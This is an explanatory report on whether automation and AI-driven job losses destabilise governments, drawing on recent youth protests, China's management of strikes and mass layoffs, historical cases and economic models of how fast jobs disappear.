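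In Tunisia and Egypt, the army abandoned the president. Egypt's generals took power after 18 days of protest. Jordan's youth unemployment was about as high as Tunisia's in 2011, but the king kept the army's support, replaced his prime minister and stayed on the throne.

In Bangladesh, the government reserved 30 per cent of public posts for descendants of people who had fought for independence in 1971. Dhar (2026), in *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?*, traces how a protest over these quotas grew in five weeks into an uprising that forced Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina to flee. By then, state forces had killed an estimated 1,400 people. Automation had not taken the civil service jobs the students wanted, but it may have made other jobs scarcer, since garment exports roughly doubled in the decade to 2022 while the industry association's count of workers stayed at around four million. That count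 is rough, and better management or a shift to more expensive clothes could also explain the figures.

Nepal's government fell after two days of unrest. Young people were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children who showed off their wealth online, and AP's *4 years, 3 protest movements* describes how a social media ban ignited that discontent. More than 70 people died. A party backed by young voters won the next election, a result that the New York Times journalist Hannah Beech calls Generation Z's biggest win so far. Nepal has few factories to automate, and there is no evidence that machines in the Gulf states had reduced the demand for Nepali builders by 2025.

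Toto and Gutheil (2026), in *Are youth protests pathways to democracy?*, attribute the fall of Madagascar's government to youth protests combined with military defection, and point out that many similar protests did not change a regime. After eighteen days of protest, the president left on a French military aircraft and the army replaced him with the colonel whose unit had backed the protesters, so the regime broke down along with the government. The colonel promised elections within two years, but allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026) finds that the transition has yet to deliver the political renewal he promised.

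Peru's Congress removed President Dina Boluarte in October 2025 and her successor, José Jerí, in February 2026, according to the Indian coaching site Vision IAS. Peru's constitution makes it unusually easy for Congress to dismiss a president, so a president can lose office without losing the army's support or running out of money.

Some leaders lost power in elections in 2026 after protests. Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election in April. In October the party of Serbia's leader, Aleksandar Vučić, lost a parliamentary election to candidates backed by students, who had protested since a station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people in 2024. Corruption was the main issue in both countries, according to AP's *Groundswells of youthful energy topple entrenched gov’ts* (2026).

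Commentators have nevertheless connected the recent protests with AI. Experts cited in *How Global Gen Z Protests Have Shocked and Transformed Governments*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, think AI's replacement of entry-level jobs is playing a major role, but the article offers no data for this. GlobalMarkets' *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs* also presents AI as a new threat to work, without evidence that it helped bring down any of the governments. The drop in white-collar job advertisements in South Asia suggests that AI may have made life slightly harder for some graduates in Bangladesh or Nepal, but AI cannot explain complaints about job quotas and corruption that are much older than ChatGPT.

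Youth unemployment is also a poor guide to which governments fall. CFR puts it at 22 per cent in Morocco in 2024, a little above Nepal's rate, but Morocco's government survived youth protests in 2025. Scarce jobs seem to help bring people out to protest, but the loyalty of soldiers and the decisions of leaders have more influence on whether the government falls.

### How China's rulers respond to strikes

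China's Communist Party has faced thousands of strikes without coming close to losing power, partly because of how it manages local officials. When exports fell and strikes increased between 2013 and 2016, prefectures that lost more orders spent more on both repression and welfare. SCCEI reports that a fall in exports one standard deviation worse than elsewhere raised spending on public security by 2 per cent and social spending by 1.7 per cent. Campante and Chor, two of the researchers, write in ProMarket that the security spending included armed police, courts and prosecutors, and the social spending included public housing.

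Local leaders had personal reasons to act. The party secretary is a prefecture's most powerful official. The same fall in exports made Beijing 7.6 percentage points more likely to move the secretary sideways early, from an average of 16.3 per cent, and such a move damages hopes of promotion. Party secretaries under 57, who still had careers to protect, did more to maintain stability than those approaching the retirement age of 60.

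Beijing also seems to have allowed for bad luck. Campante and colleagues found that it was more likely to replace secretaries whose prefectures had "excess strikes", meaning more than their loss of exports would predict. For example, a secretary whose prefecture had two strikes per million workers when one was expected would be in more danger than a secretary whose prefecture lost more exports and had the three strikes expected. The researchers contrast this with democracies, where voters sometimes punish leaders for economic troubles they did not cause.

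Protests can even be useful to the central government. Campante and colleagues cite the political scientist Peter Lorentzen, who argued that higher officials use protests to learn about local problems. A strike over unpaid wages shows Beijing which factory and local officials to look at, and workers may come to see the central government as an ally against a bad local government.

The study measured how officials responded, and it does not establish that the extra spending prevented strikes. The system works best when complaints are local. Even the layoffs from state firms in the late 1990s produced mostly separate protests against particular employers and city governments. In November 2022, by contrast, people in several cities protested at the same time against national Covid controls, and the government abandoned most of those controls within weeks. If automation eliminated jobs across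 the country while the central government was publicly promoting it, the central government would find it harder to blame local party secretaries.

### Facial recognition

Chinese officials also respond to unrest by buying surveillance technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined reports of unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition software, which identifies people from camera images. Officials in places that had unrest bought more of this software for their police, mostly in the following three months. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

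To test whether facial-recognition software reduced later unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials cannot control. Simply comparing places with and without the software would have been misleading, because officials buy more of it where they expect trouble. The researchers found that weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more of the software. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves discouraged protest.

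The researchers measured unrest using news reports, so censorship could account for some of the apparent fall. They also caution that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI. Police purchases did strengthen the AI industry, however. Within two years of a first contract from police in an area with unrest, a firm produced about 49 per cent more software, some of it for commercial customers.

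Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Automation can therefore reduce a government's dependence on people who might refuse its orders, but it cannot eliminate that dependence, because officers still have to make arrests.

Surveillance probably works best against small protests. In Granovetter's model, a riot needs someone willing to act when nobody else has, and a camera that can identify that person makes acting first much more dangerous. Police may be unable to arrest 100,000 people in a square even if they can identify them all.

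### When force provokes a larger revolt

A country with little visible unrest may still be unstable. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that people under a repressive government hide their opposition, so each of them underestimates how many others share it. The rulers may underestimate it too. East Germany had about 90,000 full-time secret police for 16 million people. In the summer of 1989, thousands of its citizens began to leave through Hungary, which encouraged others to protest at home. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and officials there decided not to use force. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and the Communists lost power the following spring.

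If surveillance stops small protests, a government may also lose the information they provide. It then learns about a grievance only when the grievance is large enough to overcome people's fear.

Using force against protesters sometimes turns a limited complaint into a demand that the leader resign. In *Four factors explain why Gen Z toppled rulers*, Qayyum (2026) argues that leaders in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal could each have made a small concession at some point but chose to clear the streets. In Bangladesh the authorities also cut off the internet, and CFR reports that demonstrations increased. Killings give people who never cared about job quotas or social media a reason to join the protests.

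India's government instead made concessions in July 2026. After weeks of youth protests over leaked exam papers, the education minister resigned and the government accepted demands to reform the system. AsiaOne's *Modi's education minister quits as jubilant Indian youth protesters claim victory* (2026) describes demonstrators celebrating and going home.

Qayyum's cases are all governments that fell, so they don't show how often force succeeds. The civil-society network CIVICUS describes violence as the prevailing response to the recent youth protests, and most of the governments that used it are still in power. Security forces in Uganda killed about 30 people in January 2026, and President Yoweri Museveni stayed in office. Morocco combined force with concessions in 2025, arresting some 2,400 people and promising more money for health and education and 27,000 new jobs in those sectors. Berger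 and Spoerer found that repressive states in 1848 were no more or less likely than others to have a revolution, but their revolutions were more likely to be violent.

Repression is probably most dangerous to a government when it is severe enough to outrage people but not thorough enough to stop them, or when soldiers dislike their orders. Leaders cannot easily tell in advance whether either will happen. Protests that change a regime may have become less common, and allAfrica's *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (2026) dates their peak to between 1980 and 2011.

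Anger about jobs is harder to calm with a concession than anger about a ban or a minister. A government can lift a social media ban within hours, as Nepal's did, though too late to save itself. It cannot create hundreds of thousands of jobs that quickly, and people who distrust it have no reason to wait. On 10 January 2011, Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, promised 300,000 new jobs within two years, but he fled the country four days later.

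## Why the speed of job loss matters

Tunisia's president had no time to create the 300,000 jobs he promised in January 2011. A government with twenty years to replace that many jobs has more options, because many workers will retire, others will change employers and new firms will open. How much the extra time helps depends on who leaves the shrinking occupation and who was hoping to join it.

### When a transition is gradual

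A transition is gradual if an occupation shrinks no faster than the combined rate of attrition and absorption. Attrition is when workers retire or leave voluntarily. Absorption is when displaced workers and new entrants move into other work.

Suppose a bank employs 1,000 tellers. Each year 50 of them retire or leave for something else, and other employers could take on another 30 at similar pay. The bank can then cut 80 posts a year, or 8 per cent, without leaving any teller unable to find a similarly paid job. If it cuts 200 in a year, 120 tellers will be unable to find one.

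Attrition alone can shrink an occupation quickly. If a share *a* of the workers leaves each year and nobody replaces them, the share remaining after *n* years is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so the time it takes to halve the occupation is

ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *a*).

If 10 per cent of an occupation's workers leave each year and are not replaced, the occupation shrinks by half in about 6.6 years without any dismissals. If only 3 per cent retire each year and nobody else leaves, it takes about 23 years.

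Counting everyone who quits a job overestimates attrition from an occupation. The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as leaving an occupation only if they stop working altogether or take up a different one. A sewing machinist who takes the same job at another garment factory does not change the number of machinists.

People in poor countries change jobs often. Deffebach (2025), in *Subsistence Wage Employment*, followed job-seekers in Accra and found that most people who left wage jobs had quit, while layoffs were negligible. Donovan, Lu and Schoellman (2023), in *Labor Market Dynamics and Development*, compared surveys from 49 countries and found that people in developing economies both find and leave work at higher rates. In an earlier draft, they estimated that these rates were two to three times higher in the poorest countries than in the richest. An employer in Accra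 may therefore be able to halve its staff in a few years by not replacing workers who quit.

But this turnover mostly doesn't move people up. Donovan and colleagues call it a "slippery job ladder", on which workers go in and out of marginal jobs without reaching or keeping better ones. A bank may shrink its workforce smoothly, but a former teller who now sells phone credit on the street has lost most of what her old job gave her.

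Workers seem to move slowly from disrupted jobs into work that the disruption has not touched. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) inferred the rate from how long wages stayed low in disrupted jobs. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of American workers in routine jobs moved each year, compared with 1.8 per cent of Americans competing with Chinese imports and 3 per cent of Colombians whose industries lost tariff protection in 1990. At these rates, half of the workers would still be in disrupted jobs after about 26, 38 and 23 years respectively.

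### Hiring freezes in a young country

Employers who want to avoid dismissals usually stop hiring first. In a hypothetical example, an ageing country and a young country each have 100,000 office clerks, and new software removes 5,000 clerical posts in each country in one year.

| In one year | Ageing country | Young country |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who retire or leave the occupation | 5,000 | 2,000 |
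| New clerks that employers would have hired without the software | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Clerks that employers dismiss after they stop hiring | 0 | 3,000 |
| School-leavers who must find other work | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Everyone who must find other work | 5,000 | 11,000 |

The software removed the same number of posts in the young country, but the country has more than twice as many people to absorb, because its clerical workforce had been growing by 6,000 a year and now stops growing. If employers dismissed nobody, the number of clerks would fall by only 2,000, and 8,000 school-leavers would bear the entire loss. Attrition therefore protects people who already have jobs, but not those about to be hired. A gradual transition in a young country also requires the rest of the economy to absorb these school-leavers.

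The number of routine jobs in the United States fell mainly because fewer people entered them, according to a VoxEU column. Changes in how often workers quit or were dismissed explain very little of the decline.

AI may be having a similar effect in offices. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models firms that need fewer junior staff and shed senior staff mainly through attrition. In its main scenario, firms in mid-2026 need 15 per cent fewer juniors than in late 2022. Payroll data show a fairly similar fall of 11 per cent in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. But the model also predicts a fall of 7 to 14 per cent in senior staff, whereas the data show senior employment flat or rising. The Inter-American Development Bank (2026) warns that in Latin America and the Caribbean, the entry-level jobs in which young people learn practical skills are the most exposed to AI.

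The main advantage of a young workforce is that young people adapt more easily than older workers. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, assumes that older displaced workers are more likely to give up and less likely to complete retraining, so the same automation does more damage in an ageing country. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, found that the American labour market adjusted to computers entirely through young people entering the growing activities, rather than older workers moving into them. But a country can benefit from this flexibility only if some activities are growing. If few are, having many school-leavers adds to the problem.

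### Why a fast loss strands more people

Suppose a factory dismisses 1,000 people, each of whom needs six months to find other work. Dismissing them all in one week leaves the town with 1,000 people out of work at the same time, while spreading the dismissals evenly over ten years leaves about 50 looking for work at any moment. A strike or march is much easier to organise among 1,000 unemployed people than among 50.

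In practice the search would probably take longer than six months for the 1,000, because they would compete for the same vacancies and training places. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, built a model around this kind of congestion and fitted it to American data. AI eventually automates 35 per cent of work in every scenario, so only the speed differs. Displaced workers queue for retraining, and the number who complete it each year is

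*Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 × *U* ÷ *Z*)),

where *U* is the number of people in the queue and *Z* is the most that the system can handle in a year. The figure 1.26 is the yearly rate at which people finish when there is no queue, which means that retraining takes about ten months on average.

Suppose the system can handle 2.6 people a year for every 100 in the workforce. If two of every 100 are in the queue, about 1.6 finish each year, and the average wait is around 15 months. If eight are in the queue, the system is almost at its limit, and the wait is more than three years. People who face a wait that long are more likely to give up and leave the workforce.

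Levy Yeyati compared a transition that takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final extent with one that takes 4.4 years. At its peak, automation displaces 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year in the slower transition and almost 9 per cent in the faster one. The share of displaced workers who leave the workforce for good is 8 per cent in the slower transition and 26 per cent in the faster one. With half as much retraining capacity, the shares are 24 and 45 per cent.

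These percentages depend on assumptions about how Americans respond to unemployment benefits and would not apply to Ghana or Bangladesh. In the model, people who give up move to an option such as disability insurance or early retirement, which most workers in poor countries do not have. There, a long queue would mean more crowded informal work and lower earnings.

Speed also matters because new firms take time to start hiring. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, find that in the United States between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about a million. Both authors are affiliated with micro1, a company in the AI industry. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25 per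 cent and then recover.

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of how Americans change occupations. During the gradual automation of recent decades, movement between occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the shift in labour demand. In a scenario where AI reaches the same scale by 2030, such movement absorbs less than a third at first, and wages fall more sharply in exposed occupations.

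In all three models, rapid automation can damage the economy even when the final amount of automation is the same. None of them includes protest or elections, so evidence of the political effects has to come from history.

### American telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Around 1920 these operators, almost all of them young women, made up about 2 per cent of working women in the United States. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, installed machines that let callers dial for themselves.

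*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) draws on company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date each city's change to dial telephones. It compares 261 smaller cities that changed by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. The switch took a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation, and the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

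The researchers followed the women who lost these jobs by linking their census records over ten years, using family trees to trace those who had married and changed their names. Operators in cities that changed to dialling were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later. This removed about a third of the difference that would otherwise have existed between them and similar women in other jobs. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and those who still worked were more likely to have moved to lower-paying occupations.

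Women who reached working age later did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in cities that switched to dialling during the Great Depression, when few employers were hiring.

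The operators had shown that they could act together in April 1919, when thousands of them in New England went on strike for higher pay and won within a week. But automation did not provoke a comparable movement. One likely reason is that AT&T automated one city at a time. Only 32 per cent of its telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978. Operators in different cities therefore lost their jobs in different years. Turnover was also as high as 40 per cent a year, so many of the women had not expected to stay.

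In *Adjusting to Automation*, a Broadstreet blog post, Feigenbaum writes that the displaced women, who had worked as telephone operators, were left to fend for themselves, with little sign of a policy response. One newspaper, reporting on the change in Indianapolis in 1925, joked that 25 of the 250 operators were about to marry, but the researchers found little evidence that displaced operators were more likely to marry.

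An emerging economy today could repeat the American experience only if other employers were hiring as fast as American offices were in the 1920s, when they took on large numbers of young women who had finished high school. In many countries where AI now threatens clerical jobs, it threatens those of typists and secretaries as well as telephone staff.

### Concentration in place, occupation and season

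The speed of job losses and their concentration in one occupation or region are separate dangers. Threshing machines took away the main winter work of one occupation in one part of England within a few years, so the Swing riots cannot show whether speed or concentration mattered more.

Of the factors that may make job losses destabilizing, concentration in one place has the most evidence. Murders rose in the Mexican towns and Brazilian regions hit hardest by trade, and in England the link between threshing machines and riots was weaker in parishes near manufacturing towns. Marienthal is a counterexample, since almost the whole village lost its work and political life there shrank. Researchers who compare towns are also more likely to find local effects, because this method cannot detect harm that falls equally on every town.

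Workers find it harder to recover from job losses that are concentrated in similar occupations. An accounts clerk whose job disappears would normally look for work as a payroll or insurance clerk, but the same software can do much of that work too. Fan estimates that because robots and AI each affect groups of occupations with similar skills, workers recover only about 20 per cent of their lost wages by changing occupation. This is good evidence of economic harm, but not of unrest.

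Only the Swing riots, which followed the loss of winter work, support the idea that job losses concentrated in one season are dangerous. Mechanical harvesters could have a similar effect on migrants who live all year on a few months of harvest pay, but a single episode is weak evidence.

None of these studies compared a fast job loss with a slow one of the same size in similar places. The case that speed itself causes unrest therefore depends on economic models and on the fact that people who lose work together can protest together. It seems most likely that losses become dangerous when more people lose work than nearby employers can hire, which happens most easily when one town loses jobs quickly.

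### Slow losses in India and Britain

Indian hand spinning and weaving declined over most of the nineteenth century. British mills sold more and more yarn and cloth in India after 1813, when Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on the trade. By about 1880, imports probably supplied more than half of the cloth Indians bought. The machines were in Lancashire, so this was an early case of jobs lost to automation abroad. Hand spinners, most of them women working at home, suffered most. Weavers survived longer because they could use cheap British yarn.

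The economist Amiya Bagchi estimated that the share of people in one part of Bihar who depended on industry fell from 18.6 per cent around 1810 to 8.5 per cent in 1901. The share fell by less than 1 per cent a year, which is slower than workers ordinarily retire. Other historians dispute the figures. Marika Vicziany questioned whether the early surveys were reliable enough for the comparison, and Tirthankar Roy has emphasised that millions of handloom weavers were still working in the twentieth century.

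In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the East India Company mutinied, and a revolt spread across northern India. In a proclamation that August, rebels complained that English goods had put weavers and other craftsmen out of work. Irfan Habib and other Marxist historians regard the weavers' distress as one source of support for the rebels. Eric Stokes, who studied the revolt district by district, put more weight on land, taxes and the decisions of local leaders. Bengal, where Dhaka's fine muslin trade had already collapsed, stayed mostly quiet, which also counts against a simple link between job loss and revolt. The weavers' losses probably gave some people a reason to join a revolt that soldiers had started. The British suppressed it, but the Company lost its right to govern India in 1858.

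British workers waited decades to benefit much from industrial machinery. In *Engels' Pause*, Robert Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Allen argues that the new technology needed so much capital that profits took a growing share of income until investment caught up. After the middle of the nineteenth century, wages grew about as fast as output per worker. Some economists, including Gregory Clark, estimate that wages began to rise earlier.

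Even if the pause was shorter than Allen thinks, it lasted longer than many people's working lives. It also shows that defining a gradual transition by the number of jobs can miss a fall in pay. The pay of cotton handloom weavers fell by more than half in the two decades after 1805, while their number was still growing.

Millions of people signed the Chartist petitions of 1839 to 1848, which demanded votes for working men. Parliament rejected them and the government survived. Slow job losses may be less likely to bring down a government, but they can build up for years before anyone in power feels a need to act. If an occupation shrinks by 3 per cent a year, no single year looks like a crisis, yet after 23 years half the jobs have gone.

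### The cost of slowing down

Slower automation also means slower income growth, and so less money that could compensate people who lose work. Georgieva thinks AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, which would leave the world economy about 5 per cent larger than it would otherwise be.

Levy Yeyati calculated that shortening the transition from 14.6 to 4.4 years is worthwhile if AI eventually raises output per worker by at least 7.2 per cent. This threshold counts some of the time that people spend outside work as a benefit to them. If only market output counts, the threshold is 12 per cent. Two scenarios based on research by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put the gain at 4.1 and 9.4 per cent, so the faster transition would be justified only in the second scenario, and only if time outside work counts. The calculation gives no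 extra weight to the losses of displaced workers, so a government worried about unrest would want a larger gain before accepting the faster transition.

Lehr and Restrepo find that a temporary tax of 7.5 to 10 per cent on the machines and software that replaced routine American jobs would have been worthwhile between 1985 and 1995, with the rate falling afterwards. They find no overall gain from slowing technical progress itself, because that also makes the economy less productive. They also conclude that Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 per cent in two years, should have done so more gradually. Such a fast reform would have made sense only if about 20 per cent of affected workers could move to unaffected jobs each year, but only 3 per cent did.

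A country that depends on exports has less power to slow automation. If the Philippines taxed AI in its call centres, foreign clients could move their calls to India or buy the software themselves. The Philippine workers would lose their jobs just as quickly, and the country would also lose the profits and tax revenue. A government can more easily slow automation in work for local customers, such as banking or public administration. It could do the same for exports only if its competitors agreed to slow down too, and they would gain from refusing.

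### How fast AI is likely to arrive

AI is improving much faster than earlier machines did. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index appeared. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance work is one of the services emerging economies sell abroad, so the index tests AI on work similar to the jobs at issue.

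The share of projects an AI agent can complete does not measure how many jobs will disappear, because a client whose agent fails on more than half of its projects still needs someone to find the failures and redo the work. Firms also have to reorganise before they can use a new technology. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that AT&T took nearly a century to automate connecting calls because almost everything else in the company depended on how the operators worked. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, told GlobalMarkets that the technology moves faster than the organisations that use it.

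The fast job losses that some have forecast have not happened so far. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts two views from within Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the head of economics, found no significant effect on the American labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Neither view has yet been proved right, because McCrory was writing before the latest jump in the index and Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

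AI is also reaching poorer countries quickly. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach them, electricity 40 and the internet 20, according to the World Bank. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business around it. Georgieva reports that rich countries are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income ones. The IDB attributes the slow spread of earlier technologies in Latin America to informality, weak competition and uneven skills.

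Low wages slow adoption too, though not for every worker. Suppose, with invented figures, that software costing $300 a month can do half of a clerk's job. A firm in Dhaka that pays a clerk $250 a month would save only $125 in wages, so it doesn't buy the software. But if an outsourcing company in Dhaka charges a London firm $800 a month for a similar clerk's work, the London firm can save $400 by spending $300, so it buys the software and halves its order.

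The speed of job loss in exported services depends largely on how quickly firms in rich countries automate, and these firms have good infrastructure and high costs. Jobs in call centres, software and freelance work could disappear within a few years, while most jobs in farming, street trade and small local firms change slowly. These export jobs are a small share of employment in most emerging economies, but they tend to be in a few large cities, and many of the graduates whom governments have most reason to fear work in them.

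High turnover would hide much of the loss at first. If 30 per cent of a country's call-centre workers left the occupation each year, employers could halve their staff in two years without dismissing anyone. The next two years of graduates would lose out, and they would have no employer to strike against and no claim to severance pay.

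## What governments have done to absorb large job losses

Help for graduates who miss out on call-centre jobs will probably have to come from the state. AI has not yet cost enough jobs to test how well governments provide this help, but governments have dealt with much larger losses from other causes. The largest in an emerging economy were in China, where state-owned firms laid off 28.18 million people between 1998 and 2003, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Employment Situation and Policies* (2004). That equals about 11 per cent of urban employment in 2003. China Labour Bulletin estimates that six in ten state-firm workers lost their jobs between 1998 and 2004.

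Under central planning, China's state firms had hired far more people than they needed, and in the 1990s many were losing money to private and foreign competitors. *Labour market aspects of state enterprise reform in China*, an OECD paper, puts the surplus at 20 to 25 per cent of the firms' industrial workers. Overstaffing and competition, rather than automation, were the main causes of the job losses. The government moved slowly on job cuts at first because it feared unrest, and sped up when the firms' losses became too expensive to cover.

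### How China staged the layoffs

Workers who lost their posts became *xiagang*, or "off post", which meant that they stopped working but stayed on the firm's books. From 1998 the government promised them support in stages:

1. For up to three years, a re-employment centre inside the old firm paid a basic allowance and pension and medical contributions, and offered job advice and a training course.
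2. Those still without work could then draw unemployment insurance for up to two years.
3. After that, a household whose income per person was below a local minimum could claim a small top-up.

A worker laid off in 1998 might therefore not have had to live on the minimum income alone until 2003. By then many older workers could retire, and younger ones had had five years to find other work.

The central government spent 73.1 billion yuan on this support over the six years. That is about 2,600 yuan for each person laid off, or roughly two months' pay for a factory technician. Firms, city governments and insurance funds were supposed to pay as well, but many had no money.

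In practice, the policy therefore fell well short of its design. Giles, Park and Cai surveyed five large cities at the end of 2001 for *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?* They found that unemployment had reached double digits in all five, older workers and women suffered most, and public assistance reached few of those affected. The official urban unemployment rate was only 4.3 per cent in 2003, partly because it left out people who were off post.

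China Labour Bulletin's *Subsistence living for millions of former state workers* reports that the number of people receiving the minimum income rose from 1.84 million in 1998 to 21.88 million in June 2005. The average payment was 154 yuan a month, less than an eighth of what an urban worker earned. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Pan argues that officials later gave the payment to people they considered threats, such as released prisoners, because it gave officials a reason to visit them regularly. Poorer neighbours who got nothing resented this, so the policy caused some of the discontent it was meant to prevent.

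The government also says that it retrained 13 million laid-off workers between 1998 and 2000 and that 65 per cent of them found jobs. Without a comparison group of similar workers who received no training, nobody can say how many would have found work anyway.

### Liaoyang and Daqing in 2002

Most laid-off workers in China never protested on a large scale. The biggest protests were in the spring of 2002 in the north-east, the country's old centre of heavy industry. Leung (2002), in *The Third Wave of the Chinese Labour Movement in the Post-Mao Era*, counts about 50,000 protesters in the oil city of Daqing and 30,000 in Liaoyang, a city of metal and textile factories.

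The dispute in Liaoyang began at a ferroalloy plant that had once employed about 12,000 people. Human Rights Watch's *Paying the Price* (2002) describes how workers petitioned officials for almost four years about unpaid wages and managers they accused of stealing from the firm. The plant went bankrupt in November 2001, owing some workers two years' pay. Unemployment in the city was about 25 per cent.

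On 11 March 2002 a senior local politician said on television that Liaoyang had no unemployed people. About 17,000 people, most of them laid off, marched over the next two days. City leaders met their representatives and promised that the police would not arrest anyone, so the workers went home. Five days later, plainclothes men seized one of the organisers, Yao Fuxin. Participants estimated that more than 30,000 people from about twenty factories then marched to demand his release.

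The city paid the plant's workers half of their back wages and part of their severance, and it charged four organisers with illegal assembly. A court later sentenced Yao to seven years in prison and another organiser, Xiao Yunliang, to four. China Labour Bulletin's *The Liaoyang Protest Movement of 2002-03* accepts that the government defeated the movement, but argues that the protesters still won a significant victory by staying peaceful and attracting support from abroad.

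The Daqing workers were better off. The state oil company had offered about 80,000 of them lump sums of up to 100,000 yuan (about $12,500) to leave. Their pension and medical contributions then rose by 46 per cent, and in early 2002 the company stopped paying their heating subsidy. One woman who had opened a shop with her payout told Human Rights Watch that the company had lied. Her complaint fits Gurr's theory of relative deprivation, since she was not especially poor but objected to losing something she had been promised. Protesters set up an independent union and held up a train bound for Russia for half an hour to attract foreign attention.

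Both movements stayed within their own cities. The workers' demands were local because local managers and mayors owed them money. The Liaoyang workers wrote to President Jiang Zemin asking him to intervene. Workers from a bankrupt factory in one city and an oil company in another had little to negotiate together. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee calls this pattern "cellular" in *Against the Law* (2007).

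The central government also told local officials to isolate the protesting workers from those in other provinces and industries, and it banned press reports on the protests. Liaoyang's official newspaper described contact between factories as evidence of a crime.

### Growth, migration and repression in China

Economic growth probably did more than welfare to absorb the laid-off workers. State employment fell by 34.7 million between 1990 and 2003, while private firms and self-employment in the cities gained almost 36 million jobs. Xie (2003) counted 4.1 million people laid off by state firms who still had no work at the end of 2002. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué on Labor and Social Security in 2004* puts the number at 1.53 million two years later. Part of that fall occurred because the government was abolishing the "off post" category and registering people as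 ordinary unemployed.

The largest protests broke out in north-eastern cities, which had few private jobs and were also the least able to pay wages and allowances on time. The scarcity of jobs suggests that growth mattered too, but it is unclear from the protests whether the lack of jobs or the lack of relief mattered more.

Migration helped laid-off workers less. The number of rural people working away from their home townships rose from 15 million in 1990 to 98 million in 2003, and many of them competed with laid-off workers for city jobs. The laid-off workers were often middle-aged, and many had bought their flats cheaply from their employers. Owning a flat gave them somewhere to live even without a wage, but it also made it harder to leave a city with few jobs.

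Repression can explain why the 2002 protests did not spread, but it explains less convincingly why most of the 28 million laid-off workers never joined a protest. Human Rights Watch judged the government's response relatively restrained compared with its campaigns against would-be opposition parties, perhaps because the Communist Party claims to rule on behalf of workers.

Russia is a useful comparison with China because its output fell by about 40 per cent in the 1990s. Firms often kept workers on the books without paying them for months. Protest was limited, apart from some large strikes, such as those by miners who blocked railways in 1998. The political scientist Debra Javeline found in *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003) that unpaid Russians were more likely to protest if they could name someone responsible, and that most could not, because employers, local governments and the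 federal government all blamed one another. China's growth may therefore be a better explanation for its workers' recovery than for its government's survival.

### Public works in India and a jobs programme in Liberia

Researchers can study a single policy more precisely, especially when a government introduces it in some districts before others. India's rural employment guarantee began in 200 poor districts in 2006 and covered the whole countryside by 2008. It promised every rural household up to 100 days a year of unskilled work, such as digging ponds and building roads, at the minimum wage.

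Thiemo Fetzer studied how India's rural employment guarantee affected insurgent violence in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (2020). Before the programme, a poor monsoon reduced harvests and farm wages, and violence rose afterwards. Once the guarantee was in place, more people took public jobs after a bad monsoon, incomes depended less on rain, and the link between rainfall and violence disappeared. This matches the opportunity cost account, in which men are more likely to join armed groups when they have less income to give up.

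Other studies of the same programme found mixed effects on violence. Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann (2017) found that Maoist-related violence rose in the first months, mainly because the police attacked the insurgents more often. Khanna and Zimmermann suggest that villagers who expected to benefit gave the police more information. Aditya Dasgupta, Kishore Gawande and Devesh Kapur (2017) found that violence fell, but mostly in states whose officials could run the programme well.

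Public works would have to continue for years after automation, because machines replace workers permanently, while a failed monsoon lasts only a season. They would also pay far less than factories or offices. Such work might have suited the English threshers of 1830, who lost their winter work but still had the harvest, but it is unlikely to satisfy a graduate who wanted to work in a bank.

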